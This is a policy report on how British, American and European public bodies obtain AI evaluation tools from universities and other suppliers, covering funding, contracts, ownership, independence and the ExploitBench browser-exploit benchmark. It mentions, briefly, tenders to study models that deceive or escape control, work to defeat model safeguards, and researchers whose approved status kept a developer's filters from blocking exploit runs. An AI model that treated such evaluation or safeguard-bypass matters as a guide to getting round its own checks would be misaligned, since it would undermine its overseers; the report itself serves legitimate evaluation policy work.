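For a group building a benchmark, £200,000 is useful but not generous. Model usage for ExploitBench's original experiment cost about $108,000, which would take up roughly £80,000 of the grant. The rest might pay one researcher for a year or two, with little left for fixing the benchmark. The grant calls also asked for research on broad themes rather than for tests UK AISI intended to run, so a successful applicant might produce a good benchmark that the institute never uses.

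The bounty was aimed much more directly at tools. In November 2024 the institute offered to pay for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds. A bounty suits a group that has already built most of a test for its own research much better than one starting from nothing, which may have to fund the work itself and then have the institute reject it.

UK AISI also makes research agreements with public institutes. It announced a partnership with Inria, France's national institute for digital science, in February 2024, and later studied data poisoning with the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. A university that contributes scarce expertise to such a project may gain access to staff and computing it could not buy with a small grant. The data-poisoning work produced research findings rather than a benchmark, so such agreements may be better for testing an idea than for getting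 a finished tool adopted.

### UK AISI's contracts and the Mila report

Most of the outside tools UK AISI is known to have obtained came from companies and non-profits, such as the security firms that worked on its hacking puzzles and cyber ranges. Their staff could work to a government's timetable, which is harder for academics with teaching duties and doctoral students with theses to finish.

Such work is hard to price. Tenderbase's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists a research and evaluations contract worth between £100,000 and £1 million, awarded to one unnamed supplier. The listing gives a buyer's address in Liverpool that does not match the institute's department, so the figures may be wrong.

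The terms are much clearer for Mila, an academic research institute in Montreal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent department, awarded Mila a £720,000 contract to deliver the 2025/2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. UK AISI had coordinated the interim version in 2024, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair.

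DSIT's award notice, *International Resource* (2025), shows how quickly a department can hire an academic supplier it has already chosen. DSIT picked Mila by direct award, meaning without an open competition. It published the decision on 19 May 2025 and then waited eight working days, a standard pause that gives other suppliers time to object. Work could begin on 3 June and had to end by 31 March 2026. DSIT justified the purchase by saying it needed a specialist organisation that could "identify, source and recruit the experts".

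Under the contract, DSIT paid for a report and the work of assembling its contributors, not for an evaluation tool, so the contract is only a partial guide to how the department would buy one. Unlike a published report, a benchmark needs repairs and reruns for as long as anyone uses it. If DSIT bought a benchmark on the same terms, the academics would receive an average of £72,000 a month for ten months and would then have to find somebody else to pay for upkeep. The department would also have to specify in advance what counts as a working test, including how well its grader must perform and which models it must run on.

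### CAISI's budget and staff

Congress approved $1.85 billion for NIST for the 2026 financial year, including at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ quotes the instruction that "up to $10,000,000" should expand NIST's work through CAISI, so the amount could be lower. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House asked for full funding of NIST's AI work for the 2027 financial year and gave the same $10 million figure for CAISI.

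IFP, a Washington think tank, instead puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers it too small for the job. IFP's figure may include money that CAISI receives from elsewhere in NIST. Both figures are far below UK AISI's budget.

There is no reliable public figure for the size of CAISI's staff, but its budget gives a rough upper limit. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for models, computers or outside suppliers. CAISI therefore has a strong reason to use free academic tools and little money to pay the people who build them.

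That could change if Congress passes the bill to give the centre a legal basis, which according to Roll Call would also authorise funding for it. But Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget bill.

### NIST's centre at Carnegie Mellon and the members' consortium

The largest documented American payment to a university for this kind of research came from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, rather than CAISI itself. In September 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million, equal to more than half of CAISI's annual allocation, to set up a joint centre for research on testing and evaluating modern AI. HigherGov, a database of public contracts and grants, lists the award as a project grant dated October 2024, although the joint research makes it resemble a cooperative agreement.

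Carnegie Mellon University calls the centre AIMSEC, short for AI Measurement Science and Engineering. The centre intends to cover subjects including education, finance, transport and energy, a much broader range than the cyber and biological threats CAISI concentrates on. It may do more to improve measurement methods than to supply tests of dangerous capabilities. ExploitBench comes from the same university, but its known outside support came from AI developers, and there is no good reason to count it as a product of the NIST grant.

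The centre outlasted the Biden administration that created it. In January 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *AIMSEC / NIST Acknowledgements* still listed the wording and award number for researchers to use when crediting NIST. It is unclear how much of the $6 million remained by then, or whether the centre has stayed the same size since.

Universities without such a grant can apply to join the NIST AI Consortium, whose members work with NIST on how to measure AI. NIST changed its name from the AI Safety Institute Consortium in May 2026, when it widened the group's goals. The consortium has six task groups, according to FedScoop. Those closest to academic evaluators' work cover testing, the science of evaluation, and chemical and biological security.

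To join, an organisation sends a letter of interest describing the technical skills it can contribute. NIST takes qualified applicants in the order they apply. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* reports that successful applicants must sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and that NIST will not treat information in the letters as proprietary. A group that includes unpublished test questions or an unreleased method in its letter therefore risks having them disclosed.

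A university that joins the NIST consortium probably gains more influence than funding. Members can help shape the methods that NIST recommends, and they meet people who may later want to use their tools. But NIST alone decides who may join any separate national security research, and tests of dangerous capabilities would most likely fall under that research. The consortium also had a long quiet period. NIST expected its activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, and it is too early to judge what the new groups will produce.

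A CRADA can also cover a single project. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced one between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for secure computation between organisations. If the research succeeds, a developer might be able to run a university's held-out benchmark without seeing the questions, and the university might get a score without seeing the model's weights.

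### SecureBio's ordering agreement

CAISI has made at least two agreements for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. One is with SecureBio, a non-profit that builds such tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio (2026) calls the agreement its first major government contract for biological evaluations. SecureBio's second such contract is with the European Commission.

The American deal is a basic ordering agreement, which settles general terms before the buyer knows exactly what it needs, how much of it or at what price. The agency then places separate orders for particular pieces of work. Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* lists SecureBio's agreement as expected to last one year, until 16 August 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether CAISI extended or replaced the agreement.

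SecureBio has not said how much the deal was worth. In October 2025, a company called Signature Science won an agreement for similar benchmarks, under which CAISI can place orders up to a ceiling of $3 million (Signature Science, 2025). SecureBio's terms may be similar, but a ceiling would not show what it earned, because a supplier under this kind of agreement can receive several large orders, one small one or none at all.

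A university could find such uncertainty hard to manage. It cannot easily hire a virologist for work that may never arrive, and it may be unable to release one from teaching if the work does arrive. A specialist non-profit or company, by contrast, can move staff between customers. University researchers may therefore have a better chance of contributing as advisers or subcontractors, provided the main supplier agrees in advance to let them publish their methods.

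### Ownership and publication

Ownership of a tool depends more on how a government obtains it than on the country. When a government adopts a tool informally, the authors keep their copyright, and their licence sets the terms of use. Under a permissive licence, such as the MIT licence that covers Inspect, a government can change a test and keep its version private without telling the authors or sharing the scores.

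US federal grants are a good fit for public benchmarks. The rules generally let a university hold the copyright in what it makes, while the government keeps a free licence to use the work for its own purposes. NIST also wants results from the Carnegie Mellon centre to be public, and in its guidance on acknowledgements it asks for permanent identifiers for data and other outputs as well as for papers.

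Contracts are more restrictive. A US agency normally gets broad rights over data and software that a supplier first produces under a federal contract. Under a CRADA, the partners negotiate their rights, and the government can keep some results confidential for up to five years. Code that CAISI's own staff write has no copyright in the United States, so anyone there may reuse it once it is public, but CAISI does not have to release it. CAISI published its changes to AgentDojo and has kept PortBench's tasks private.

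British grants usually let the university own the material it produces. Under a service contract, the department may either own the new material or get a wide licence to use it, so two contracts with UK AISI could affect a group's later work quite differently. Tests of biological or cyber threats may also come with limits on publication, whoever owns them.

A group can avoid much of the difficulty by dividing the work. It can use grant money to build the environment, the grader and a public set of tasks, and release them under an open licence. It can then write a private set of tasks for the government under a contract. The contract should list the existing code as the university's property, and let the group publish its method and report faults in the grader. Otherwise, a researcher who finds an error in the public test might be unable to say that the private version has it too.

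### Length of support

None of the routes provides dependable money for long-term upkeep. Mila's contract lasted just under ten months, and SecureBio's agreement was due to last a year. The Carnegie Mellon centre was still running 15 months after its award, but that is a short time for a benchmark that governments want to use to compare models over several years.

Congress funds CAISI one year at a time, which makes it hard for CAISI to promise a university a second or third year of payment. UK AISI can do so more easily after the Budget, but its size doesn't guarantee stable support for outside groups. It was already far better funded than CAISI when budget limits contributed to the cut in Arcadia Impact's capacity to maintain Inspect Evals.

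A government can keep using a tool it adopted informally for longer than either kind of funding lasts, because there is no agreement to expire. Stanford's Cybench, for example, still counts toward CAISI's overall capability score. But a government that has made its own copy of a tool needs the original researchers less, and may not tell them about the faults it finds.

### Exposure to political change

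Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change in Munich, together with a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory and a focus on risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons, according to Startups Magazine's *UK's AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*. NIST (2025) described the renamed American institute, CAISI, as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI.

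Existing support for universities survived both changes. UK AISI opened its systemic safety grants under its old name and announced the winners under its new one, and the Carnegie Mellon centre kept its award. Future applications are probably at greater risk, since a group that studies cyberattacks now fits both bodies' priorities much better than one that studies, for example, the effects of chatbots on schools.

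CAISI's second name change, to CAISSI, was more political. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's page for the centre still lists work under both names. Renaming the centre does little harm to a test, but a group with a pending agreement should check that the office and official named in it are still in place.

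Changes of leadership are more disruptive. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. A university could easily have dealt with all three before signing an agreement. Reuters relayed a report that in about April Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, and that the three staff due to move to the White House would report to them.

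UK AISI is also exposed to politics. It sits inside a government department, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Closeness to ministers can bring money as well as interference. Some people make the same argument about CAISI and the White House, as ABC News notes, but so far the new money has gone to UK AISI.

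For academic suppliers, the loss of published results may matter more than any of these changes. On 26 June 2026, US senator Budd wrote to the two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). CAISI still released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and the joint findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July. Both are Chinese models, and the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The order may have covered only American models, or it may have taken effect later, since Congress was asking in August why the reports had stopped.

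A research group can therefore no longer count on a public report to show that CAISI runs its benchmark. Before helping CAISI, the group should ask for a letter confirming which version the centre used and for what purpose, even if the scores stay secret. Its members can show the letter to funders and promotion committees. An official who has promised the letter in writing is also more likely to remember it after a reorganisation.

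## How European public bodies obtain evaluation tools

UK AISI and CAISI mostly use test results to inform governments and developers. The European Commission can also use such results to order changes to a model or fine its developer. Because developers can contest these decisions, the Commission has formal rules on who may run tests for it, and it wants some tests that developers have never seen. It buys those tests through contracts. The EU's research programme also pays for open methods and benchmarks, which suit universities better.

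### Testing powers under the AI Act

Under Article 89 of the AI Act, the AI Office monitors whether developers of general-purpose models comply with the law. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text as amended to July 2026, allows the office to test a model for compliance if the information it has already demanded is insufficient. The office may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. It must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, before either kind of test.

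These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Until then the Commission depended on developers' goodwill, as UK AISI still does. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began. *EU engages 'closely' with frontier models on cyber risk, digital chief says* (Newman, 2026) reported that talks were still under way on 19 May. The Commission had confirmed by 1 June that it had access, and the approaching deadline may have helped.

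*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission may demand a programming interface, the source code, the model's weights or access to the computers that host it. It may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees. No university programme offers comparable access to a closed model.

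The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection. This matters for long agent runs, since connection failures partly explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor coached results on ExploitBench. The Commission can make a developer switch off logging that would record the tests, too. That would make it safer to run a held-out benchmark on a closed model, although the questions would still pass through the developer's computers unless the Commission obtained the weights.

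### Independent experts and contested results

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it can choose them in three ways. It can invite applications, either for a single evaluation or for a standing list from which it later picks people without another competition. It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel, a group of independent specialists set up under the AI Act. It can also buy the work through ordinary EU procurement.

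The scientific panel may be the simplest of these routes for academics, because its members need no further selection. The panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, known as a qualified alert, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation. But members join as individual experts, so membership doesn't give a university team a contract or money to build a benchmark.

Whichever route they take, experts must be independent of developers, keep business secrets confidential and have adequate information security. A university researcher could get much deeper access to a model than a developer's own programme allows, but confidentiality could prevent them from publishing most of the findings. A group that needs papers to win its next grant should agree on what it can publish before accepting an appointment.

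A test also has to withstand challenge during the procedure for imposing a fine. Under the European Commission's rules, a company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings against it, in up to 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It receives every document that the findings mention, with secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can normally see the Commission's whole file without deletions, provided they don't pass its contents on. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional circumstances, and its internal documents are exempt from disclosure.

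The rules do not specify whether a private test's questions and grader count as internal documents. If they do not, experts hired by a developer could examine the grader for faults like those in the first version of CVE-Bench, which counted some failed attacks as successful. A supplier should therefore be prepared for these experts to read its code, even if the test is never published.

Evaluation records may also be needed after the contract that funded them ends. The Commission generally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, or longer if there is a court case. A fine for conduct in August 2026 could therefore come in 2031, or as late as 2036 even without a court case. The supplier should hand over the exact versions, settings and transcripts behind each score while the people who understand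 them are still on the project.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has completed an evaluation under Article 92. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and compliance evaluations normally follow such requests.

### The €9.08 million tender

The AI Office has some capacity to test models itself. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In a July 2025 joint exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes, it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on AI agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). But the office has to cover risks ranging from nerve agents to discrimination, and in 2025 it invited outside contractors to help.

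The tender has six parts, or lots, and organisations could bid for each one separately. Five lots each cover one type of risk, and the sixth covers software for testing agents. In its notice for the tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission asks for broadly the same work in all five risk lots, though the amount varies:

- workshops with the AI Office to describe how a model could cause harm and set thresholds for concern;
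- new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission";
- the adaptation of existing public tests to the resulting risk framework;
- a standard procedure and report template for assessing risk with those tools;
- more complex studies on request, such as attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, or experiments that measure how much a model improves a person's abilities;
- regular briefings on new models, risks, incidents and testing methods.

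CAISI combines many tests into one capability score, so a benchmark can be useful to it just by separating strong models from weak ones. The AI Office's contractors start from a scenario, so a benchmark is more useful to them if its results relate to that scenario. If the scenario were a criminal group using a model to attack browsers, ExploitBench would fit well, and the threshold might be a certain number of complete attacks with protections on. A test of general hacking puzzles would be harder to connect to that threshold, even if it ranked the models correctly.

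Contractors can use an academic group's public benchmark without giving the group a contract. This saves public money, but the group may get no payment for repairing the benchmark. The group should publish enough detail for a contractor it has never met to install the test correctly.

For the sixth lot, the Commission asks for software, cloud computing support and a method for running many kinds of benchmarks, especially complex ones for agents. Much of this overlaps with Inspect, and it is unclear whether the winner is building on Inspect or replacing it.

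The tender's total planned value was €9.08 million, an average of about €1.5 million per lot. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by an adviser at Tendery.ai, a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, lists the planned value of each lot. The total was slightly higher in the formal notice of July 2025, at €9.33 million, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian tender listing. The listing does not break this figure down by lot, so the final budget for each lot may differ a little from the planned one.

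### The winning groups

The non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the first lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists the six organisations involved and gives a duration of three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to defeat models' safeguards. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech. Its project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

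| Lot | Subject | Planned value | Known suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyberattacks and hacking tools | €2 million | Unclear |
| 3 | Models that deceive people or escape their control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead unclear |
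| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group (lead), TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark; experts from Leiden and Oxford universities |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

The first lot has no university among its members or subcontractors. The fifth involves academics from Leiden and Oxford, whom Technopolis Group calls "academic experts" without saying whether their universities hold subcontracts or they advise as individuals. The same group includes TNO, a Dutch public research organisation. Universities therefore have at most a supporting role in the two lots with a known leader, though one could still be a main contractor in another lot. The cyber lot would best suit a group like the one behind ExploitBench.

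At its planned value, the first lot is worth €600,000 a year. An equal split among the six organisations would give each €100,000 a year, roughly enough for one specialist. The actual split is probably uneven, but the money has to cover workshops, briefings and safety studies as well as new tests.

SecureBio's share of the work shows how an existing benchmark can help a supplier win a contract. SecureBio will bring its Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework, write new tests for biological threats that existing tests miss, compare models' scores with those of human experts, and build software to run biological tests consistently. A university group with a respected test could make a similar offer to a larger bidder.

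Some suppliers now work for more than one government, so the same mistakes can spread between governments, as they can with shared software. SecureBio also has an agreement with CAISI, and SaferAI reviewed UK AISI's risk assessment methods for about £64,000, according to Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*. UK AISI received only one bid for that review.

### Obstacles for university bidders

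Universities were allowed to bid. The adviser at Tendery.ai thought that an organisation with fewer than 15 people would need a partner, and that one with more than 50 people and three years of history could apply alone. Bidders also needed at least one substantial earlier project. Most universities would meet these conditions easily, so a lack of size or experience can't be the reason for their small role.

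The adviser's explanation is that AI tenders routinely go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork but have little expertise in AI. The adviser has an interest in this argument because Tendery.ai sells help with bids, although the post offers that help free. The results only partly support the argument. Technopolis is an established consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers, but the first lot went to specialists in AI safety and biological threats.

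The kind of work is probably a bigger obstacle. Besides building tests, the contractor for each risk lot must answer requests at short notice and brief officials for three years. That is hard to fit around teaching, and tools private to the Commission are of little use for a thesis. The timetable was also awkward. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), bids were due on 25 August 2025, about six weeks after the formal notice and at the end of the summer holidays.

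UK AISI used an existing government purchasing system for AI services to hire a research partner on cyber and autonomous capabilities, so a university would have had to register with that system before it could compete for the contract. UK AISI received 18 bids, according to the award notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement website.

A university usually does better as a subcontractor with one well-defined job, such as writing tasks, checking a grader or recruiting human experts for comparison. The lead contractor handles the briefings and paperwork. The university should ask early for permission to publish its methods, because it will have less bargaining power once the lead contractor has signed with the Commission.

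### Horizon Europe grants for open methods

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, offers academics more money and fewer restrictions. In 2025 it invited proposals for new ways to assess general-purpose models, partly to support the AI Office's evaluations. The budget was €7 million, enough for two grants of €3 million to €4 million each, according to *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a guide from Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers on EU research funding. Each grant is larger than any lot in the tender.

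Applicants could propose ways to forecast new capabilities, test for economically important or dangerous ones, or explain how capabilities arise inside a model. Dangerous capabilities could include help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Teams had to include specialists in the social sciences or humanities.

*Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, the official call text on CORDIS, requires open access to the results unless there is a legitimate reason to restrict it. In that case, applicants must explain how developers, policymakers and others will still get the results. Projects should also produce example benchmarks and make them available to these groups. A team could therefore restrict access to dangerous biological questions, but could not withhold an ordinary benchmark just to keep its scores valid for longer.

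Developers can train their models on an open benchmark. The AI Office could avoid this problem by taking a method from a Horizon project and paying a contractor, chosen by tender, to write private tasks for it. Neither programme requires this, but it would give universities a part in enforcement without asking them to keep all their work secret.

The Commission received 28 proposals for the grants and judged 20 good enough to fund. Those 20 requested €75.2 million in total, more than ten times the budget. Seven proposals scored at least 14 out of 15, but the Commission chose only two and put one on a reserve list. It is unclear which two projects won. The Polytechnic University of Valencia was among the universities that planned to bid. It sought partners on the matchmaking site b2match (2025), proposing open-source tools and trials in healthcare, finance and education.

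The call also excluded some of the most experienced groups, including those at Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Berkeley. Ideal-ist lists the eligible participants as organisations in EU member states, Iceland, Norway, Canada, Israel, South Korea, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Organisations in these countries needed extra guarantees if owners elsewhere controlled them.

Grants of this kind are slow. Applications closed on 2 October 2025, and Ideal-ist estimates that the winners had until early June 2026 to sign their agreements. Work could therefore take up to eight months to begin, while ExploitBench went from publication to a perfect score in less than four. The projects also have modest technical targets. On a nine-level scale of technical readiness, they start at level 2, where a technology is little more than a concept, and aim for level 5, where it works in a realistic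 setting. The AI Office would still have to turn the result into a dependable tool. Horizon money is therefore better suited to developing new methods, or software that generates fresh tasks, than to producing a fixed set of difficult questions.

### The Joint Research Centre and proportionate tests

The Commission also has its own scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), whose staff can work with the AI Office without a tender. Their best-documented joint contribution is a method for judging tests. According to Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026), nine researchers from the office and two from the JRC published a paper in *Science* in February 2026 on how much testing is enough. The paper grew out of a workshop that the office held in April 2025.

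The paper applies proportionality, a principle of EU law that limits the burdens public authorities may impose. It turns the principle's three legal steps into questions about a test:

- Suitability: does the test provide enough information about a specific risk?
- Necessity: would a less intrusive or cheaper test provide comparable information?
- Balancing: is the information worth the burden?

GPQA Diamond would probably fail the first step as evidence about biological weapons, because it covers science in general and barely separates the leading models. ExploitBench seems better suited to assessing browser attacks. Its grader needs only the files an agent submits, so a request for the model's weights would be hard to justify at the second step. The third step might limit repeat runs if the extra precision would not affect the decision.

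The method is hard to apply in practice because someone must measure how informative each test is before comparing them. The money and hours a test requires are easy to record, but there is no agreed unit for information about a risk. The paper recommends that researchers document the effectiveness and burden of their tests and compare them with relevant alternatives. For a small group, this could mean running several other benchmarks on the same models, which is expensive. A cheaper first step would be to publish the cost per run, the kind of access required and the error margin at different numbers of runs.

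Knowledge4Policy stresses that the authors wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper does not commit the AI Office. But most of them work there, and the Commission's rules of July 2026 also require access to be appropriate to an evaluation's purpose. A supplier that documents why its test needs a certain level of access will therefore help the office defend the test if a developer challenges it.

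### France's INESIA

National bodies in Europe can support this work, but the Commission has the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. To form it, the government linked four existing public bodies without creating a new legal entity. They are Inria, the national institute for digital science; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; and PEReN, a government team of digital specialists.

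This arrangement puts researchers inside the evaluation body. Inria's scientists can work on a test with specialists in measurement and security without first winning a contract, and they still have a permanent employer when a project ends. But each institute has its own priorities and budget, so a shared benchmark could still have no one responsible for repairing it. INESIA also can't use the AI Act to compel a developer to provide a model. It is unclear whether the AI Office uses any of INESIA's tests.

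Other countries may struggle to copy even this modest arrangement. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in industry, the Future of Life Institute reported. He was speaking about enforcing the AI Act in general, but the same shortages would affect a national testing institute.

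### The EU, UK and US arrangements compared

The table compares the three main bodies in late 2026. The amounts of money are not directly comparable because the European figures cover outside contracts and research grants, while the British and American figures are whole annual budgets.

| | EU: AI Office | UK: UK AISI | US: CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines | None; relies on voluntary agreements | None of its own; relies on voluntary agreements and the administration's wider influence |
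| Main suppliers of tools | Non-profits and consultancies, with some public research institutes and academic experts | Its own staff, security firms and non-profits, plus published academic tests | Its own staff and published academic tests, plus specialist biology suppliers |
| Main routes for an academic group | Subcontract under a tender, Horizon Europe grant, or appointment as an expert | Research grant, service contract, bounty or informal uptake | Informal uptake, unpaid research agreement or subcontract |
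| Money | €9.08 million planned for the tender, with the two known projects lasting three years; €7 million for Horizon research | Roughly $80 million a year, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million a year |
| Publication of tools and results | New tender tools private; Horizon results normally open | Inspect and many findings public; some tests and research private | Some methods public; private benchmarks and no recent reports on individual models |
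| Access to closed models | Compulsory if needed, up to the full weights | By consent; the White House interrupted it for 17 days in September 2026 | By agreement, sometimes before release and with system-level safeguards off |

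## Judging whether a supplier is independent

The European Commission requires its outside experts to be independent of developers, but "independent" can mean several things. A university group may take no money from a developer and still depend on it for access to a model. Another group may run every test itself while one of its members advises a company whose model it is testing. A buyer therefore learns more by asking six narrower questions with checkable answers.

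| Question | Evidence to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Grants, contracts and the value of any credits | A group may avoid a finding that could cost it the next payment |
| Who gave access to the model? | The access agreement | The developer can refuse next time |
| Who ran the test? | A list of runs, with the operator of each | The operator controls the settings and can discard runs |
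| Who saw the results first? | The date on which each party received the scores | An early reader can press for changes |
| Who could block publication? | The terms on confidentiality and approval | Unwelcome results may never appear |
| Where do the authors work, or plan to work? | Declarations of jobs, consulting, shares and job offers | An author may gain from a particular result |

A developer that tests its own model has both a motive to distort the result and the opportunity to do so. Other people can have a motive because of money or a job, and they have the opportunity if they run the test.

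### Two accounts of the ExploitBench runs

The ExploitBench preprint of May 2026, by two Carnegie Mellon researchers, acknowledges credits from Anthropic but states that the company had "no involvement in the measurements themselves" and that the researchers alone conducted all the experiments. In Anthropic's post of 22 May, however, Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to the Carnegie Mellon researchers, who verified them.

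These accounts conflict over who ran four of the nine models, and the researchers' website supports Anthropic's version. In a third-party copy of the site from June 2026, Lee and Brumley say that they have no access to Mythos. Anthropic ran its models on its own infrastructure, using the researchers' code, containers and grader. It then returned the records, which they "audited, reproduced and manually verified". They ran the other developers' models themselves. It is unclear whether they have also corrected the paper, which other researchers are more likely to cite than the website.

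The researchers were right to explain this publicly, and the preprint discloses both the credits and a collaboration agreement for Mythos. But the error affects the benchmark's most important result, that only Mythos completed an attack in the main condition. The researchers could not run Mythos, yet someone who read only the preprint would wrongly conclude that they had run it and had seen its scores first.

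According to the website, Lee and Brumley had joined OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for approved security research. This probably explains why OpenAI's filters did not stop their GPT-5.5 runs.

The terms of the Mythos agreement are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have blocked publication. OpenAI lets evaluators publish without its approval if they independently test a model after its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Even if Anthropic had the same rule, it would not have covered Mythos, which the company had not released to the public.

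### What verification from transcripts can establish

ExploitBench is unusually easy to verify because the researchers can regrade the files that an agent submitted. If a file takes control of V8 in a fresh container, the attack is real regardless of who ran the model. A failure is harder to interpret. Lee and Brumley warn that differences between machines can stop a genuine attack from working. The Decoder reports that Lee also reviewed the Mythos transcripts one by one. A specialist reading them could notice a hint from a person, a changed instruction or an attack that appears with no work leading up to it.

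Transcripts don't show whether a developer has withheld other runs. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing an attack in each run. The chance of at least one success in three runs is 66% (1 − 0.7³). If the developer secretly makes six runs and returns the best three, the chance that they include a success rises to 88% (1 − 0.7⁶), even though every transcript is genuine.

There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. The researchers counted the three runs with the lowest identification numbers, which would have made selection harder if Anthropic numbered the runs before starting them and returned all five for each task. Publishing the number of runs also helps. The June leaderboard shows two coached Mythos runs instead of three for one flaw, so readers can see that one of the 123 runs is missing and that it could hardly affect the average.

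It is also hard to prove from the records which model produced them. One of the researchers' automatic checks looks for a provider substituting a different version of the model, but when the developer hosts the model and writes the record, this check relies on the developer's own label. A transcript also cannot rule out that the developer had trained the model on the same 41 flaws, although the researchers could not have ruled that out by running the test themselves either.

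A second measurement by someone else is better protection. CAISI had its own access to Mythos and tested it on its own version of ExploitBench. Mythos scored about five points lower there than on the leaderboard but was still far ahead of GPT-5.5. Hidden runs might explain a few points of the leaderboard score but are very unlikely to explain the main finding. Epoch AI similarly compares the GPQA Diamond scores that developers report for their own models with scores from its internal runs.

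### Brumley's work for Bugcrowd

Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon and the chief AI and science officer of Bugcrowd, and the ExploitBench website discloses both jobs. Bugcrowd sells training environments in which AI models practise finding, exploiting and repairing security flaws. In his post for Bugcrowd, he promotes these environments alongside the benchmark and writes that the company's job is to help developers improve on what ExploitBench measures. He also writes that Bugcrowd already works with some of the leading AI labs, but does not name them.

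Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) credits the launch of ExploitBench to Bugcrowd, in collaboration with experts at Carnegie Mellon, while Lee and Brumley call it a Carnegie Mellon project. According to the article, Bugcrowd's chief executive, Dave Gerry, described the benchmark and the training environments as complementary.

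Bugcrowd benefits if developers take ExploitBench seriously and their models have room to improve. This gives it a reason to promote the benchmark, but not to favour one model unless a developer in the ranking is also a customer. A government user should ask Brumley whether any ranked developer is a Bugcrowd customer, and whether Bugcrowd has sold any of them practice on V8 flaws. Such practice could raise a developer's score even if nobody tampered with the test.

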